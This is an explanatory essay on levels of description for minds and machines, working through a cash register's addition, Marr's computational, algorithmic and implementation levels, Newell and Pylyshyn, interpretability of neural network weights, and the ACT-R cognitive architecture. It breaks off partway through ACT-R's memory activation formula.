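# Levels of description for minds and AI: cognitive architectures compared with neurons, gates and code

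## One machine described as transistors, gates, code and purpose

A level of description is a vocabulary for stating what a system is and does. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, defines a level as a system of concepts and categories through which someone might describe or explain the world. Physiologists describe a brain in terms of cells and electrical pulses, while psychologists describe the person who has it in terms of beliefs, memories and goals. Computers can also be described at several levels, from voltages to program steps to the job their owners bought them to do. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for decades about how such vocabularies relate, especially about whether talk of beliefs and goals explains anything that a complete account of the neurons would not. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, since researchers can inspect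 every number inside an AI system and still disagree about what the system is doing.

A cash register is an easier place to begin, because engineers understand it all the way down.

### One sum, six descriptions

Suppose an ordinary shop till adds two prices, 47 cents and 38 cents, and displays 85. The till stores each price as a whole number of cents, and its small processor handles eight binary digits (bits) at a time.

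Physically, the addition can be described as a pattern of voltages, without reference to prices. A transistor is an electrical switch in which the voltage on one terminal determines whether current flows between the other two. During the addition, many of these switches open and close, and the wires between them settle near 5 volts or near zero.

Logic designers ignore the exact voltages and write 1 for high and 0 for low. A small group of transistors then counts as a logic gate, a component whose output bit depends only on its input bits. A NAND gate, for instance, outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Nine NAND gates can form a one-bit adder, which adds a single column of a binary sum. It takes a bit from each number plus the carry from the column to the right, and outputs a sum bit and a carry for the next column.

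| Bit of first price | Bit of second price | Carry in | How many inputs are 1 | Carry out | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | one | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | one | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | one | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | two | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | two | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | two | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | three | 1 | 1 |

In binary, 47 is 00101111 and 38 is 00100110. A row of eight such adders outputs their sum, 01010101, which is 85. The third adder from the right receives a 1 from each price and a carried 1, so the last row of the table applies.

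The adders do this work because the processor has reached an instruction to add. At the level of machine instructions, the processor copies the number at one memory address into a register (a small store inside the processor), adds the number at a second address, and copies the result to a third. According to *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), the processor reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into electrical signals, which switch on the arithmetic unit that contains the adders.

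A programmer wrote the line `total = price_1 + price_2` in a program's source code, and a compiler (another program) translated it into the three instructions. The line uses names where the instructions use addresses.

A fifth description leaves out the programming language as well and gives only the procedure, which is to start at the rightmost column, add the digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest to the next column and repeat. A child with a pencil does this in base ten (7 and 8 make 15, so the child writes 5 and carries 1), and the row of adders does it in base two.

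Finally, the till is totalling a bill. The shopkeeper wants to charge the customer what the two items cost together, so the machine adds the prices instead of multiplying them.

| Description | What a reader can predict from it | What a reader can repair with it | What a reader can rebuild from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages in transistors | Heat, power use, failure on a weak battery | A burnt-out transistor | A copy of this chip |
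| Logic gates | Every output bit, and how many gates a signal must pass | A carry that goes to the wrong column | The same adder out of another kind of switch |
| Machine instructions | The contents of each register after each step | A result that lands at the wrong address | A different processor that runs the same program |
| Source code | The value of `total` for any two prices | A line that adds the wrong items | The same program on a different processor |
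| Carrying procedure | Which sums need a carry, and in which column | A forgotten carry | The addition on paper or in gears |
| Purpose | What the customer ought to pay | A till that ignores a discount | Any device that totals bills, by whatever method |

The differences between these levels are easier to see when the machine fails than when it works. If one transistor fails and the carry out of the third column is always 0, the till displays 77, and nothing in the source code explains why. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the general point in *The Knowledge Level* (1981). He called the levels of a computer approximations, because errors at a lower level spread upward and produce behaviour that cannot be explained at the higher level.

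If the hardware is sound but the programmer typed `price_1` twice, the till displays 94. Every transistor switches correctly and every adder matches its truth table, so an engineer who tests each of them will find no fault. If the second item was half price but nobody entered the discount, 85 is the wrong bill even though the chip, the program and the procedure are all faultless.

### What makes something a level

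The choice of six levels is arbitrary. Newell's hierarchy runs from devices through circuits and logic to the symbol level, which is the level of programs. In his address, he proposed another level above it, at which an observer describes a system by its knowledge and goals. The University of Toronto's course list *Levels of a computer system* has thirteen entries between the user's commands and electricity. *Structural Levels of the PDP-8*, by Bell, Newell and Siewiorek, presents a hierarchy for one real computer, from its overall structure down to its circuit electronics.

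*Computer Engineering*, a text on hardware design, distinguishes levels by the language used to describe them. Systems can be nested repeatedly inside larger systems and still belong to one level, as long as engineers describe them all in the same terms. By this test, a one-bit adder and a row of eight adders share a level because both are described in bits, while a transistor and a gate are on different levels because they are described in different terms.

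In a good design, each level's language is complete enough to use alone. Newell remarked that programmers need not know logic circuits and logic designers need not know electrical circuits. He also held that engineers can define each level a second time, entirely in terms of the level below it. He refused to call either definition more fundamental and required that both exist and agree.

The phrase "higher level" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Sometimes it means a bigger thing made of smaller parts, as the processor has adders for parts and the till has a processor. Sometimes it means a description of the same thing with some detail left out. The line of source code describes what the transistors are jointly doing, and isn't bigger than they are. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, insists on keeping these senses separate. He treats hardware, algorithm and computation as different descriptions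 of one system, whereas a kidney is a part of an animal, and the regulation of the animal's body fluids might change while the kidney's contribution stays the same. List argues against ranking things by parts and wholes alone, citing Jaegwon Kim's example of a slab of marble, which is not a higher-level entity than the smaller pieces of marble that compose it.

List defines precisely what it means for a description to leave out detail. Each description sorts the machine's possible states into classes, with two states in the same class whenever they cannot be distinguished in the description's vocabulary. One description is higher than another if its classes are strictly coarser. For example, 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts on a wire are two states to a physicist but one state, a 1, to a logic designer. This order is only partial, so the picture of a single ladder is misleading. Biology and geology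 may both be coarser than physics without either being coarser than the other.

Not everything has a description at every level. A radio amplifier also contains transistors, but its voltages vary smoothly, so no truth table fits it. Newell stressed this when he denied that computer levels are merely abstractions. Anyone can ignore an object's look and consider only its mass, but a circuit has a logic-level description only if it works in a certain way. A high-level description is therefore a claim about the system that may be false.

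The description by purpose also refers to the shop, so it is not simply a coarser account of the chip. The same voltages could count the sheep in two fields. In Craver's example, a procedure for subtraction can carry out division if the inputs are logarithms, since the logarithm of a quotient is the difference of the logarithms. The circuit itself does not have to change, so someone who knew every voltage, but not where the inputs came from or where the outputs went, could not tell whether it was subtracting or dividing.

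Realization is the relation between a high-level state and the low-level state that makes it up on a given occasion. When the till holds the total 85, eight memory cells at particular voltages realize that total. The voltages don't occur first and then cause the total, the way pressing a key causes the display. Similarly, the energy of the moving molecules in soup constitutes the soup's temperature rather than producing it. Craver retells a story about an early edition of the Betty Crocker cookbook that apparently got this wrong, explaining that microwaves excite the molecules, which then rub together and heat the soup by friction. Philosophers still disagree about how to analyze realization, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes, but Craver reports that on most accounts the high-level state cannot change unless the low-level state changes too.

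The reverse does not hold, because a wire can drift by a tenth of a volt while the total stays at 85, and machines with nothing physically in common can hold the same total. Multiple realizability is the claim that many different low-level states can each make up the same high-level state. On the definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the differences must be relevant, so a second till with wires of another colour wouldn't count. Its biological example is memory, which humans have through the hippocampus and bees through structures called mushroom bodies. The "-ability" in the term refers to what is possible. Imagined Martians with slime for brains show at most that pain could have another realizer, while researchers who care about actual brains look for actual cases and dispute how many there are.

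### Simulating, predicting and explaining

Someone with a complete low-level description of the till can simulate it by calculating every voltage from one instant to the next. Predicting the till means stating a result in advance, which may take far less knowledge. A customer who adds in her head can predict the display correctly without knowing anything about circuits. Explaining a result means saying what it depends on, and so how it would have differed if something else had been different.

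The till with the failed transistor pulls the three apart. A perfect simulation of it, fault included, displays 77 just as the till does, and the person watching is no wiser. A cashier who keeps a list of mistakes may notice that the total is sometimes 8 cents short and never wrong by any other amount, which is already a useful basis for prediction. The engineer who finds the missing carry can say why the shortfall is always 8, because the fourth column of a binary number stands for eights. She can also say which pairs of prices will trigger it: those whose remainders on division by eight add up to eight or more. (47 leaves 7 and 38 leaves 6.)

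Jonas and Kording found this gap in a real chip, whose wiring they could simulate perfectly without coming close to understanding how it works. They mention several possible standards for understanding, such as being able to fix a broken system or, more strictly, being able to describe a part so accurately that a synthetic substitute could replace it. They also cite the scheme of the neuroscientist David Marr, who asked what problem a system solves, by what process, and in what physical form. A simulation alone meets none of these standards. It can help greatly, though, because an engineer can alter one wire in it and run it again thousands of times to find out what the output depends on. Jonas and Kording call the wiring map a crucial first step.

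### Neural networks and the two meanings of "code"

People also describe minds at several levels. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on levels of analysis uses the example of choosing a breakfast cereal. The choice can be described as a selection based on benefits and drawbacks, a process that generates options and evaluates them, or a pattern of activity in circuits of neurons. A neuron is a cell that sends an electrical pulse when the combined signals from other cells are strong enough.

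An artificial neural network loosely imitates this with arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which changes with every input while the weights stay the same. A training program sets the weights by gradually adjusting them until the network makes fewer errors on many examples. A large language model is such a network, usually with billions of weights, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Chatbots build their answers by running a large language model repeatedly.

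*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents one way to think about a neural network, in which its weights implement algorithms and different parts of the network contribute different steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those steps. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. These researchers are like someone who can see the till's gates and wants to work out its carrying procedure.

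Reading a till's code is a good way to understand the till, because the programmer already had the concepts of a price and a total and named them in the code. The code that engineers write for a language model specifies only multiplications, additions and a few other operations on whatever weights it loads. None of it concerns grammar or the capital of France, and with other weights the same code yields a different model, or gibberish. What the model has learned is in the weights. People sometimes call these "code" as well, although nobody wrote them line by line and they contain no names like "price" or "total". The claim that code cannot explain what a language model does is therefore close to obvious if "code" means the engineers' text, but if it means the weights, the claim is a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong.

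Some neural network weights can be read like a program. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) examines networks for the arcade game Breakout whose weights AI models wrote directly, without training. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the two that played well. They set only 4% and 6% of the weights, mostly to large values, with medians of 10 and 30. A network trained by trial and error had nearly all of its weights set, with a median of 0.08. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not write a strong Breakout network itself, translated Astra's network back into ordinary code that matched it in every game state. A related paper, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), compares working from the weights alone, without running the network, to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

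This is evidence that weights can be legible, but only weak evidence that a language model's weights are. The researchers suspect that whoever made the easily read networks designed a strategy first and then compiled it into weights. In a separate test of translation, two AI agents received the rules of the game and the meaning of the inputs and outputs along with the weights, so they knew the network's purpose before they started. A language model gets its weights from training, without anyone designing a strategy first, and it isn't limited to a single game.

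All six descriptions of the till are available and consistent with each other, so someone repairing a chip, correcting a program or questioning a bill can choose the one that suits the job. For a brain or a language model, some of the descriptions are missing and others are guesses, and people with different purposes recommend different ones. Which description is right for which purpose?

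## Marr's three levels of analysis

David Marr gave the best-known answer to the question of which description of a system is right. He thought it depends on whether someone is asking what problem the system solves, what process it uses, or what physical form that process takes. Marr developed this view in the 1970s, after losing faith in an approach to the brain that he had practised himself. Jonas and Kording later cited his three questions.

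### What Marr found missing

In the 1950s and 1960s, neurophysiologists recorded from single neurons and got results that seemed to explain behaviour directly. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) quotes Horace Barlow on cells in the frog's retina that fire vigorously when a small dark disc moves to and fro. An intact frog turns towards such a disc and snaps at it, so Barlow suggested that the cells were "bug detectors". David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges and bars, and Charles Gross and his colleagues found cells that respond to hands. By 1972 Barlow was arguing that an account of the signals single nerve cells send and receive is complete enough to explain how the nervous system functions.

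Marr shared the excitement at first. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a brain structure involved in learning movements, in which each of 15 million cells could learn more than 200 patterns. He later realized that even if the theory was right, it would hardly help anyone program a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm needs a large, simple memory, but it didn't explain why or what the memory should contain. He had the same complaint about feature detectors. Finding a cell that fires only when a person sees their grandmother wouldn't explain why the brain has that cell or how to build one from other cells. Marr concluded that neurophysiologists were describing the behaviour of cells without explaining it.

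Marr moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT because he thought the best way to find out what is difficult about seeing was to try to make a machine do it. He also found much to criticise there. Some researchers invented tricks for finding edges in images and ran them to see what happened. Nobody had defined exactly what an edge finder should compute, so nobody could prove that one trick was better than another. Other researchers restricted their programs to white toy blocks on a black background, and their solutions did not work on ordinary scenes.

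Marr preferred a theory of colour vision by Edwin Land and John McCann. They asked how a visual system could separate the colour of a surface from the effects of the lighting. Their answer relied on the fact that lighting usually changes gradually across a scene, whereas surface colours often change abruptly at boundaries. A system that filters out the gradual changes is left with the surface colours. Marr later decided that the theory was wrong about human colour vision, but he kept its approach of stating a precise problem, then finding a physical assumption that makes it solvable, and only then choosing a method.

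Marr's levels grew out of long discussions with Tomaso Poggio in the spring of 1976. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that he and Werner Reichardt had already distinguished circuits, algorithms and behaviour in their work on the fly. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Marr and Poggio's resulting paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels because it separated mechanisms from the hardware that realizes them. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, classes adders and memories as mechanisms, and transistors and synapses as hardware. His example there was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Someone with digital adders and multipliers would use a different algorithm from someone with a laser and photographic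 plates, but both would be computing the same thing.

In *Vision*, Marr reduced the four levels to the three that people now cite. He died on 17 November 1980 (Poggio 1981, *Marr's Approach to Vision*), before the book was published in 1982. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, leukaemia forced him to write it a few years earlier than he had planned.

### The questions, put to a till and a retina

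The computational level describes what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level describes which representations the system uses for its input and output, and which procedure turns one into the other. The implementation level describes how physical parts carry out the procedure.

Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, along with rules for applying it. For example, the number thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal makes powers of ten easy to recognize and powers of two hard, and binary does the reverse. Addition is easy in both, but multiplication is very awkward in Roman numerals. The choice of representation therefore affects which procedures are practical.

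Marr introduced the levels with a supermarket cash register. It computes addition, and he explained why by listing what people expect of shopping:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as buying the item.
- The order in which the cashier receives the goods does not affect the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately does not affect the total.
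- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Multiplication fails because a 47-cent item bought with nothing else would cost 47 × 0, or nothing. Marr says it is a theorem that these conditions define addition, which is slightly too strong. As rules of algebra, they also fit a till that cubes each price, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. That till would charge about 54 cents for items priced at 47 and 38 cents. A customer could expose it by buying the items separately and noticing that she had paid 85 cents, but this test already adds her two payments. The argument still achieves most of what Marr wanted, because it justifies the operation by facts about shopping, without relying on how the machine works inside.

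For the algorithmic level, Marr chose decimal numerals and the schoolbook procedure of carrying when a column's sum exceeds 9. He said cash registers usually work this way. A till that works in binary, like the one that added 47 and 38, differs at the same level. The transistors belong to the implementation level. Marr's example of an algorithm on unlikely hardware was a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to play tic-tac-toe by the standard method that never loses.

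The retina is a harder case, since nobody designed it. In the conversation that closes *Vision*, Marr (1982) specifies part of what the retina computes as ∇²G ∗ I. Here, *I* is the image, given as the light intensity at every point, and G is a bell-shaped weighting that blurs the image slightly, which suppresses specks. The Laplacian, ∇², compares the brightness at a point with the brightness around it, and the asterisk means that the same calculation is repeated across the whole image.

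In a single row of points, and without the blur, the calculation adds the brightness of a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own brightness. For the values 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the four inner points give 0, 40, −40 and 0, so the sign changes exactly where the brightness jumps. If the row brightens steadily instead (10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60), every inner point gives 0, so gentle shading does not appear in the result.

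Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that sharp changes in reflected light often occur along physical edges in the environment, such as the boundaries of objects. An animal that needs to find objects can therefore use a calculation that marks these changes. The retina only does the filtering, and Marr thought that cells in the visual cortex then pick out the places where the filter's output changes sign.

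At the algorithmic level, the input is an array of light intensities and the output is an array of positive and negative values. One procedure blurs the image and then compares each point with its neighbours. Another makes a narrow blur and a wide blur and subtracts one from the other, which gives almost the same result. The second procedure suits the retina, where many cells are excited by light in a small spot and inhibited by light in the ring around it, or the other way round. Nerve cells cannot fire at a negative rate, so one set of cells can carry the positive values and another the negative ones.

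The implementation is the tissue of the retina or a silicon chip. Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories built a chip that performs this filtering at television speed, and Marr printed its circuit diagram alongside the formula and a cross-section of a retina. Marr claimed only that the retina does roughly this filtering as part of its work. The retina also converts light into nerve signals and copes with an enormous range of brightness. A physiologist would want to know how the retina computes the formula, and a chemist who studies its light receptors might not care about the formula at all. Marr held that a full account must eventually satisfy both.

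Marr compared neglecting the computational level to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. Aerodynamics explains what feathers are for. People who built imitation wings and flapped them stayed on the ground, and the advance came with understanding how an airfoil provides lift. The same theory explains why a bird resembles a Boeing 747 and why neither resembles a gnat, which stays up by "treading air".

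### Three ways to misread the scheme

The computational level covers both what a system computes and why. Many readers reduce it to a list of inputs and outputs, or the mathematical function that connects them, which leaves out the why. Bechtel and Shagrir illustrate the difference with a brainstem network in cats, monkeys and goldfish that helps control horizontal eye movements. The network receives signals for the eye's velocity and produces signals for its position, so it integrates, or accumulates velocity over time. An eye that turns at 100 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second ends up 5 degrees from where it started. A complete list of the network's inputs and outputs would show that it integrates, but not why it does this rather than multiply. It integrates because the position of a real eye depends on its velocity in this way, and the network has to reproduce that relation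 to move the eye to the right place.

The same relation helped researchers discover what the network computes. They knew that it turned velocity signals into position signals, and because position is the integral of velocity, they inferred that the network integrates. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic to expect the environment to always offer such clues.

Marr distinguished the algorithmic level from the text of a program, and treated the choice of a programming language or data structure as a decision about implementation. In Terry Winograd's program about toy blocks, a procedure stood for the meaning of a term such as "pick up". Marr denied that this was a representation, because a programmer can use the instructions of a programming language to encode anything, so they impose no particular limits on what the system can represent. He made the same objection to property lists,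 which store facts as pairs such as "color: pink". He also remarked that the individual instructions of a machine-language program for the Fourier transform are useless for understanding the transform, and that people have to add comments to such code to understand it.

Marr wrote that nobody completely understands a device without understanding it at every level, though some people cite him to justify ignoring the brain. He did give the computational level priority, calling it the most neglected level and the most important, because the computations behind perception depend more on the problems to be solved than on the hardware that solves them. But he assigned some phenomena to the hardware. For example, people can match any colour with a mixture of three primaries mainly because the eye has three types of cone cell. Other phenomena need explanations at two levels. One is the Necker cube,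 a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Marr thought part of the explanation must be a neural network with two stable states, but he expected few people to accept an explanation that didn't mention that the drawing fits two different solid shapes equally well.

Marr also revised his views in response to lower-level evidence. He and Poggio proposed an algorithm for judging depth from the differences between the two eyes' images, but abandoned it when experiments on human perception counted against it. They kept the computational theory and devised another algorithm. Marr accepted that neurons might be unable to carry out the best solution to a problem. People are not very good at judging shape from shading, for example, and he suspected they rely on a cruder theory than the equations a computer can solve. He still thought the equations were worth studying as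 background for discovering the cruder theory.

### Newell's and Pylyshyn's levels

Newell's knowledge level initially looks much like Marr's computational level. An observer attributes goals and knowledge to an agent and predicts that it will choose actions it knows will further its goals. Newell called this assumption the principle of rationality. If a shopper wants milk and knows that the shop closes at six, the observer expects her to go before six, whether she remembers the closing time as a sentence or as a picture of the sign. The symbol level describes how she stores the closing time, in terms of data structures and operations on them rather than knowledge.

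Marr's levels can be applied to a retina, which has no goals or beliefs, while Newell's knowledge level describes a whole agent and takes its goals as given. Newell admitted that knowledge-level predictions are often incomplete. If two shops are equally close and both sell milk, the principle of rationality does not predict which one the shopper will choose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that he later distinguished levels by timescale as well as function.

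Marr's three levels do not settle which steps in an algorithm count as basic, a problem that the psychologist and philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn raised. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984) he used levels for meaning, symbols and physical realization, much like Newell's, and added what he called the functional architecture, the fixed set of basic operations and memory arrangements on which a mind's algorithms run. Which steps are basic depends on the machine. A processor with an instruction for addition adds in one step, but a processor without one needs several. Unless researchers know which steps are basic for people, they cannot tell whether a program solves a problem the way people do or merely arrives at the same answers. In effect, Pylyshyn restored something like the level of mechanisms that Marr and Poggio had listed in 1976 and *Vision* had dropped.

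Under Pylyshyn's test, a process is not part of the architecture if a person's beliefs and goals can change it in a way that makes sense given their content. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. The time people took rose in proportion to the angle between the objects, as if they were turning a mental picture at a steady speed. A fixed mechanism in the brain may produce this timing. But people also know that real objects take longer to turn further, and if that knowledge produces the timing, the experiment is evidence about what they know and not about the architecture. Pylyshyn raised this kind of objection to many experiments on mental imagery.

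Marr's own dispute with Newell was about programs that model human problem solving. Newell and Herbert Simon had built theirs as production systems, which are collections of if-then rules that act on the contents of a short-term memory. One of their puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. Marr charged that such work aims at mimicry rather than understanding, and put it in the same category as ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program. He thought people do such puzzles badly, so the main thing in the programs' favour was that they failed where people fail. He wanted researchers to begin with tasks that people perform fluently and without thinking, because a reliable ability probably rests on a sound method.

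Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, agree that mimicry alone would not be an explanation, but they argue that Newell and Simon offered more than that. Newell and Simon also defined problem solving as choosing a sequence of operators that transforms a given state into a goal state. In the puzzle, the states are partial assignments of digits to letters. If the solver already knows that D is 5, the rightmost column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so one operator can set T to 0 and carry 1. Cooper and Peebles place this definition of problem solving at Marr's computational level.

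Their reply explains what problem solving computes better than it explains why. They recommend separating the two questions where possible, because answers to "why" tend to be more speculative. Marr would not have accepted an answer to only the first question as a finished theory. But his charge of mere mimicry was unfair to Newell and Simon, because they had described the problem in terms that do not depend on production systems.

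### How many levels, and of what?

Marr and Poggio started with four levels. In 2012 Poggio listed five, with learning above computation and evolution above learning. He argued that an explanation of how a system acquires an ability may be deeper than an explanation of the ability itself, but conceded that any complete list of levels is arbitrary. He printed comments from two colleagues who were not persuaded. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it is another thing to analyse rather than another level. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is just one particular learning algorithm.

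Their objections are convincing, because learning and evolution explain where a system came from, which is a different question from Marr's three. Poggio's argument does weaken some of Marr's practical advice. Marr expected people to work out what seeing requires before they built seeing machines, but Poggio observed that engineers can train a machine to recognise objects without understanding the algorithm it ends up with. (In the same paper he dismissed deep learning networks as probably a distraction, a judgement that now looks mistaken.) Engineers who build such a machine may still be unable to explain how it works.

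The levels also depend on which part someone is studying. Cooper and Peebles stress that Marr gave computational accounts of components such as the retina, but never of vision as a whole. Filtering is what the retina computes, but it is also one step in the algorithm by which an animal sees. Similarly, we can ask all three of Marr's questions about a one-bit adder, although to someone studying the whole till it is just part of the implementation. Marr's scheme is therefore a set of three questions to ask about any chosen part, rather than a division of the machine into exactly three layers. This is why Bechtel and Shagrir call them levels of analysis rather than levels of organization.

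Bechtel and Shagrir argue that an explanation needs all three levels. Few people contest the implementation level, so they concentrate on the other two. Critics of the algorithmic level hold that the details of the neurons are enough. Bechtel and Shagrir reply that the way parts are organized can explain a result across many different materials. For example, John Tyson and his colleagues found networks of genes in which two components inhibit each other. They built computer models of this arrangement and found that it acts as a switch over a wide range of conditions. It takes a strong input to turn on, and then stays on until the input falls much lower. An engineer who knows this can predict what such a pair will do before finding out what the components are. Without such principles, scientists would have to simulate every mechanism separately and would have no explanation beyond the simulation.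 The details still matter, because some components do not meet the conditions under which the switch works.

Cooper and Peebles argue against stopping at the computational level. In an earlier study, Cooper and two colleagues had people diagnose imaginary patients by asking about symptoms, and compared their behaviour with models that updated probabilities, models that strengthened associations and models that tested hypotheses. With suitable extra assumptions, such as a bias towards confirming evidence or a memory that fades, all three kinds reproduced the main effects. A theory of the task alone therefore cannot identify which process people use, and it makes no direct predictions about how long they take. The result is also a difficulty for the algorithmic level, because the behaviour in this experiment did not show which algorithm people used.

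### Does the scheme reach general thought?

The philosopher José Bermúdez doubted that Marr's levels could serve as a general framework for the mind. Jurjako (2025), in *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?*, finds two arguments in his work. The first is that Marr's method needs a well-defined task. Early vision has one because it is modular, meaning that it specialises in one kind of job and draws on a limited range of information, whereas ordinary reasoning can draw on anything a person knows. The second is that even if someone managed to analyse reasoning, the mind as a whole has no task definite enough to yield algorithms.

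Jurjako replies to the first argument that reasoning can be analysed at all three levels. It takes symbolic representations as input and produces others as output, its algorithms might follow the rules of probability or of some logic, and researchers can look for the brain processes that carry them out. This removes any objection in principle, but the computational account is incomplete. Marr explained why a till adds instead of multiplying, whereas "symbols in, symbols out" describes bad reasoning as well as good. A theory of which conclusions a reasoner ought to draw, and why, would come closer to what Marr asked for.

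Jurjako applies active inference to the mind as a whole. On this theory, organisms survive by keeping themselves in states that are unsurprising for creatures of their kind. The surprise of a state s is −log P(s), where P(s) is its probability. With base-2 logarithms, a state with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 and a state with a probability of 1/1,024 scores 10. For a fish, being in water scores low and being on land scores high. An organism cannot observe the outside world directly, so on this theory its brain uses an internal model to infer the causes of its sensations. It can then reduce surprise by revising the model or by acting on the world. The mind as a whole would therefore have a function after all, namely reducing surprise.

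Jurjako offers this as a proof of concept, which is enough to answer the claim that no function could be given. It is less clear whether it meets Bermúdez's demand for a definite task. The theory also applies to single cells, and Jurjako acknowledges critics who complain that it does not pick out minds in particular. A function that people share with their own cells explains little about how they plan a journey or settle an argument. Marr might have sympathised with Bermúdez here. He thought researchers were far from understanding even one component of what people do in mental arithmetic, and advised them to study simpler abilities first.

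Cooper and Peebles also find Marr's approach harder to apply to reasoning than to vision, which he could treat as a chain of stages, each with its own job. Reasoning seems to depend on memory, attention and goals that all affect one another. Before asking why working memory (the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about) does what it does, a researcher has to ask why a mind would have such a store at all. Applying Marr's questions to general thought therefore requires a theory of the mind's parts, which Cooper and Peebles look for in cognitive architectures.

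## Cognitive architectures and how they describe reasoning

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed parts of a mind, such as its memory systems, its attention and its way of choosing what to do next, and of how these parts interact. The parts stay the same whether a person is solving an equation or reading a map, while the knowledge in them changes. Most architectures are also programs that researchers can run. The best known are ACT-R and Soar. Others include 4CAPS and LIDA, which researchers have also used to describe moral decisions.

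Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, compares architectures to programming languages and a model of a single task to a program written in one. A psychologist who models subtraction in ACT-R writes rules and facts about subtraction, but she has to use ACT-R's memory and its method of choosing rules. General-purpose languages such as C and Java would give her far more freedom. Varma considers that freedom a disadvantage, because a more constrained model is more likely to carry over to new behaviour, and because a programmer's "for loop", which repeats an instruction a set number of times, has no plausible counterpart in psychology.

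According to Varma, a cognitive architecture must specify how a mind encodes information, which elementary operations it performs and how it schedules them. Pylyshyn had sought a similar specification when he asked which steps are basic for people.

"Architecture" has two other meanings in computing. A software architecture is a plan for dividing a program into parts, such as the catalogue, basket and payment pages of a shop's website, and is not a theory of the mind. Programmers could completely change ACT-R's software architecture without changing its theory of the mind. A neural network's architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each and the connections between them. Designers usually don't reserve a layer for a job such as holding the current goal. The boundary between these architectures and cognitive ones is not sharp. Some psychologists propose networks of simple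 units as a theory of the mind's basic mechanisms, and Varma counts these as cognitive architectures. Engineers have also built agents that connect a language model to separate memory modules.

### One cycle of ACT-R

John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed ACT-R, short for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational. It consists of modules for jobs such as seeing, moving the hands and remembering. Each module exchanges information with the rest of the system through a buffer, which holds one item at a time. Declarative memory contains facts, such as 19 − 4 = 15. Procedural memory contains production rules, which have the form "if the buffers contain this, do that". The rules respond only to what is in the buffers, so a fact in declarative memory has no effect on them until the memory module retrieves it into its buffer.

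Suppose a student is solving 3x + 4 = 19. At the start of a cycle, the buffers might contain the following.

| Buffer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Goal | Solve for x, starting with the added number |
| Imaginal (the current state of the problem) | 3x + 4 = 19 |
| Retrieval (the latest fact from memory) | Empty |

ACT-R first compares its rules with the buffers. Suppose it has three rules that concern equations:

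- *Recall:* if the goal is to remove the added number and the equation has the form ax + b = c, request the answer to c − b from declarative memory.
- *Count:* under the same conditions, count down b steps from c.
- *Answer:* if the equation gives x by itself, type its value.

The rules for recalling and counting both match, with 3 for a, 4 for b and 19 for c. The answer rule does not match yet. Only one rule can act in each cycle, so ACT-R compares the utilities of the two candidates. A rule's utility is a running estimate of how well it has worked. ACT-R adds random noise to each utility and picks the rule with the higher total, so a student who normally recalls the answer will occasionally count instead.

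The utilities change with experience. When a rule with utility U leads to a reward, its utility becomes U + α(R − U), where α is a learning rate, commonly 0.2, and R is the reward minus the number of seconds since the rule acted. Slower methods therefore receive smaller rewards. If counting has a utility of 2 and leads to a reward of 10 three seconds later, R is 7 and the utility rises to 2 + 0.2 × (7 − 2) = 3.

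Suppose recall wins this time. The rule takes about 50 milliseconds to act, and it only sends the request for 19 − 4. When declarative memory places 15 in the retrieval buffer, a different rule matches and rewrites the equation as 3x = 15. The next few cycles handle the division in the same way. Retrieval takes up most of the time, so ACT-R's predictions about speed depend heavily on how long each retrieval takes.

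### How long a memory takes to retrieve

ACT-R gives each fact in declarative memory an activation, which is higher if the person has used the fact often or recently. The basic part of it is

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d)),

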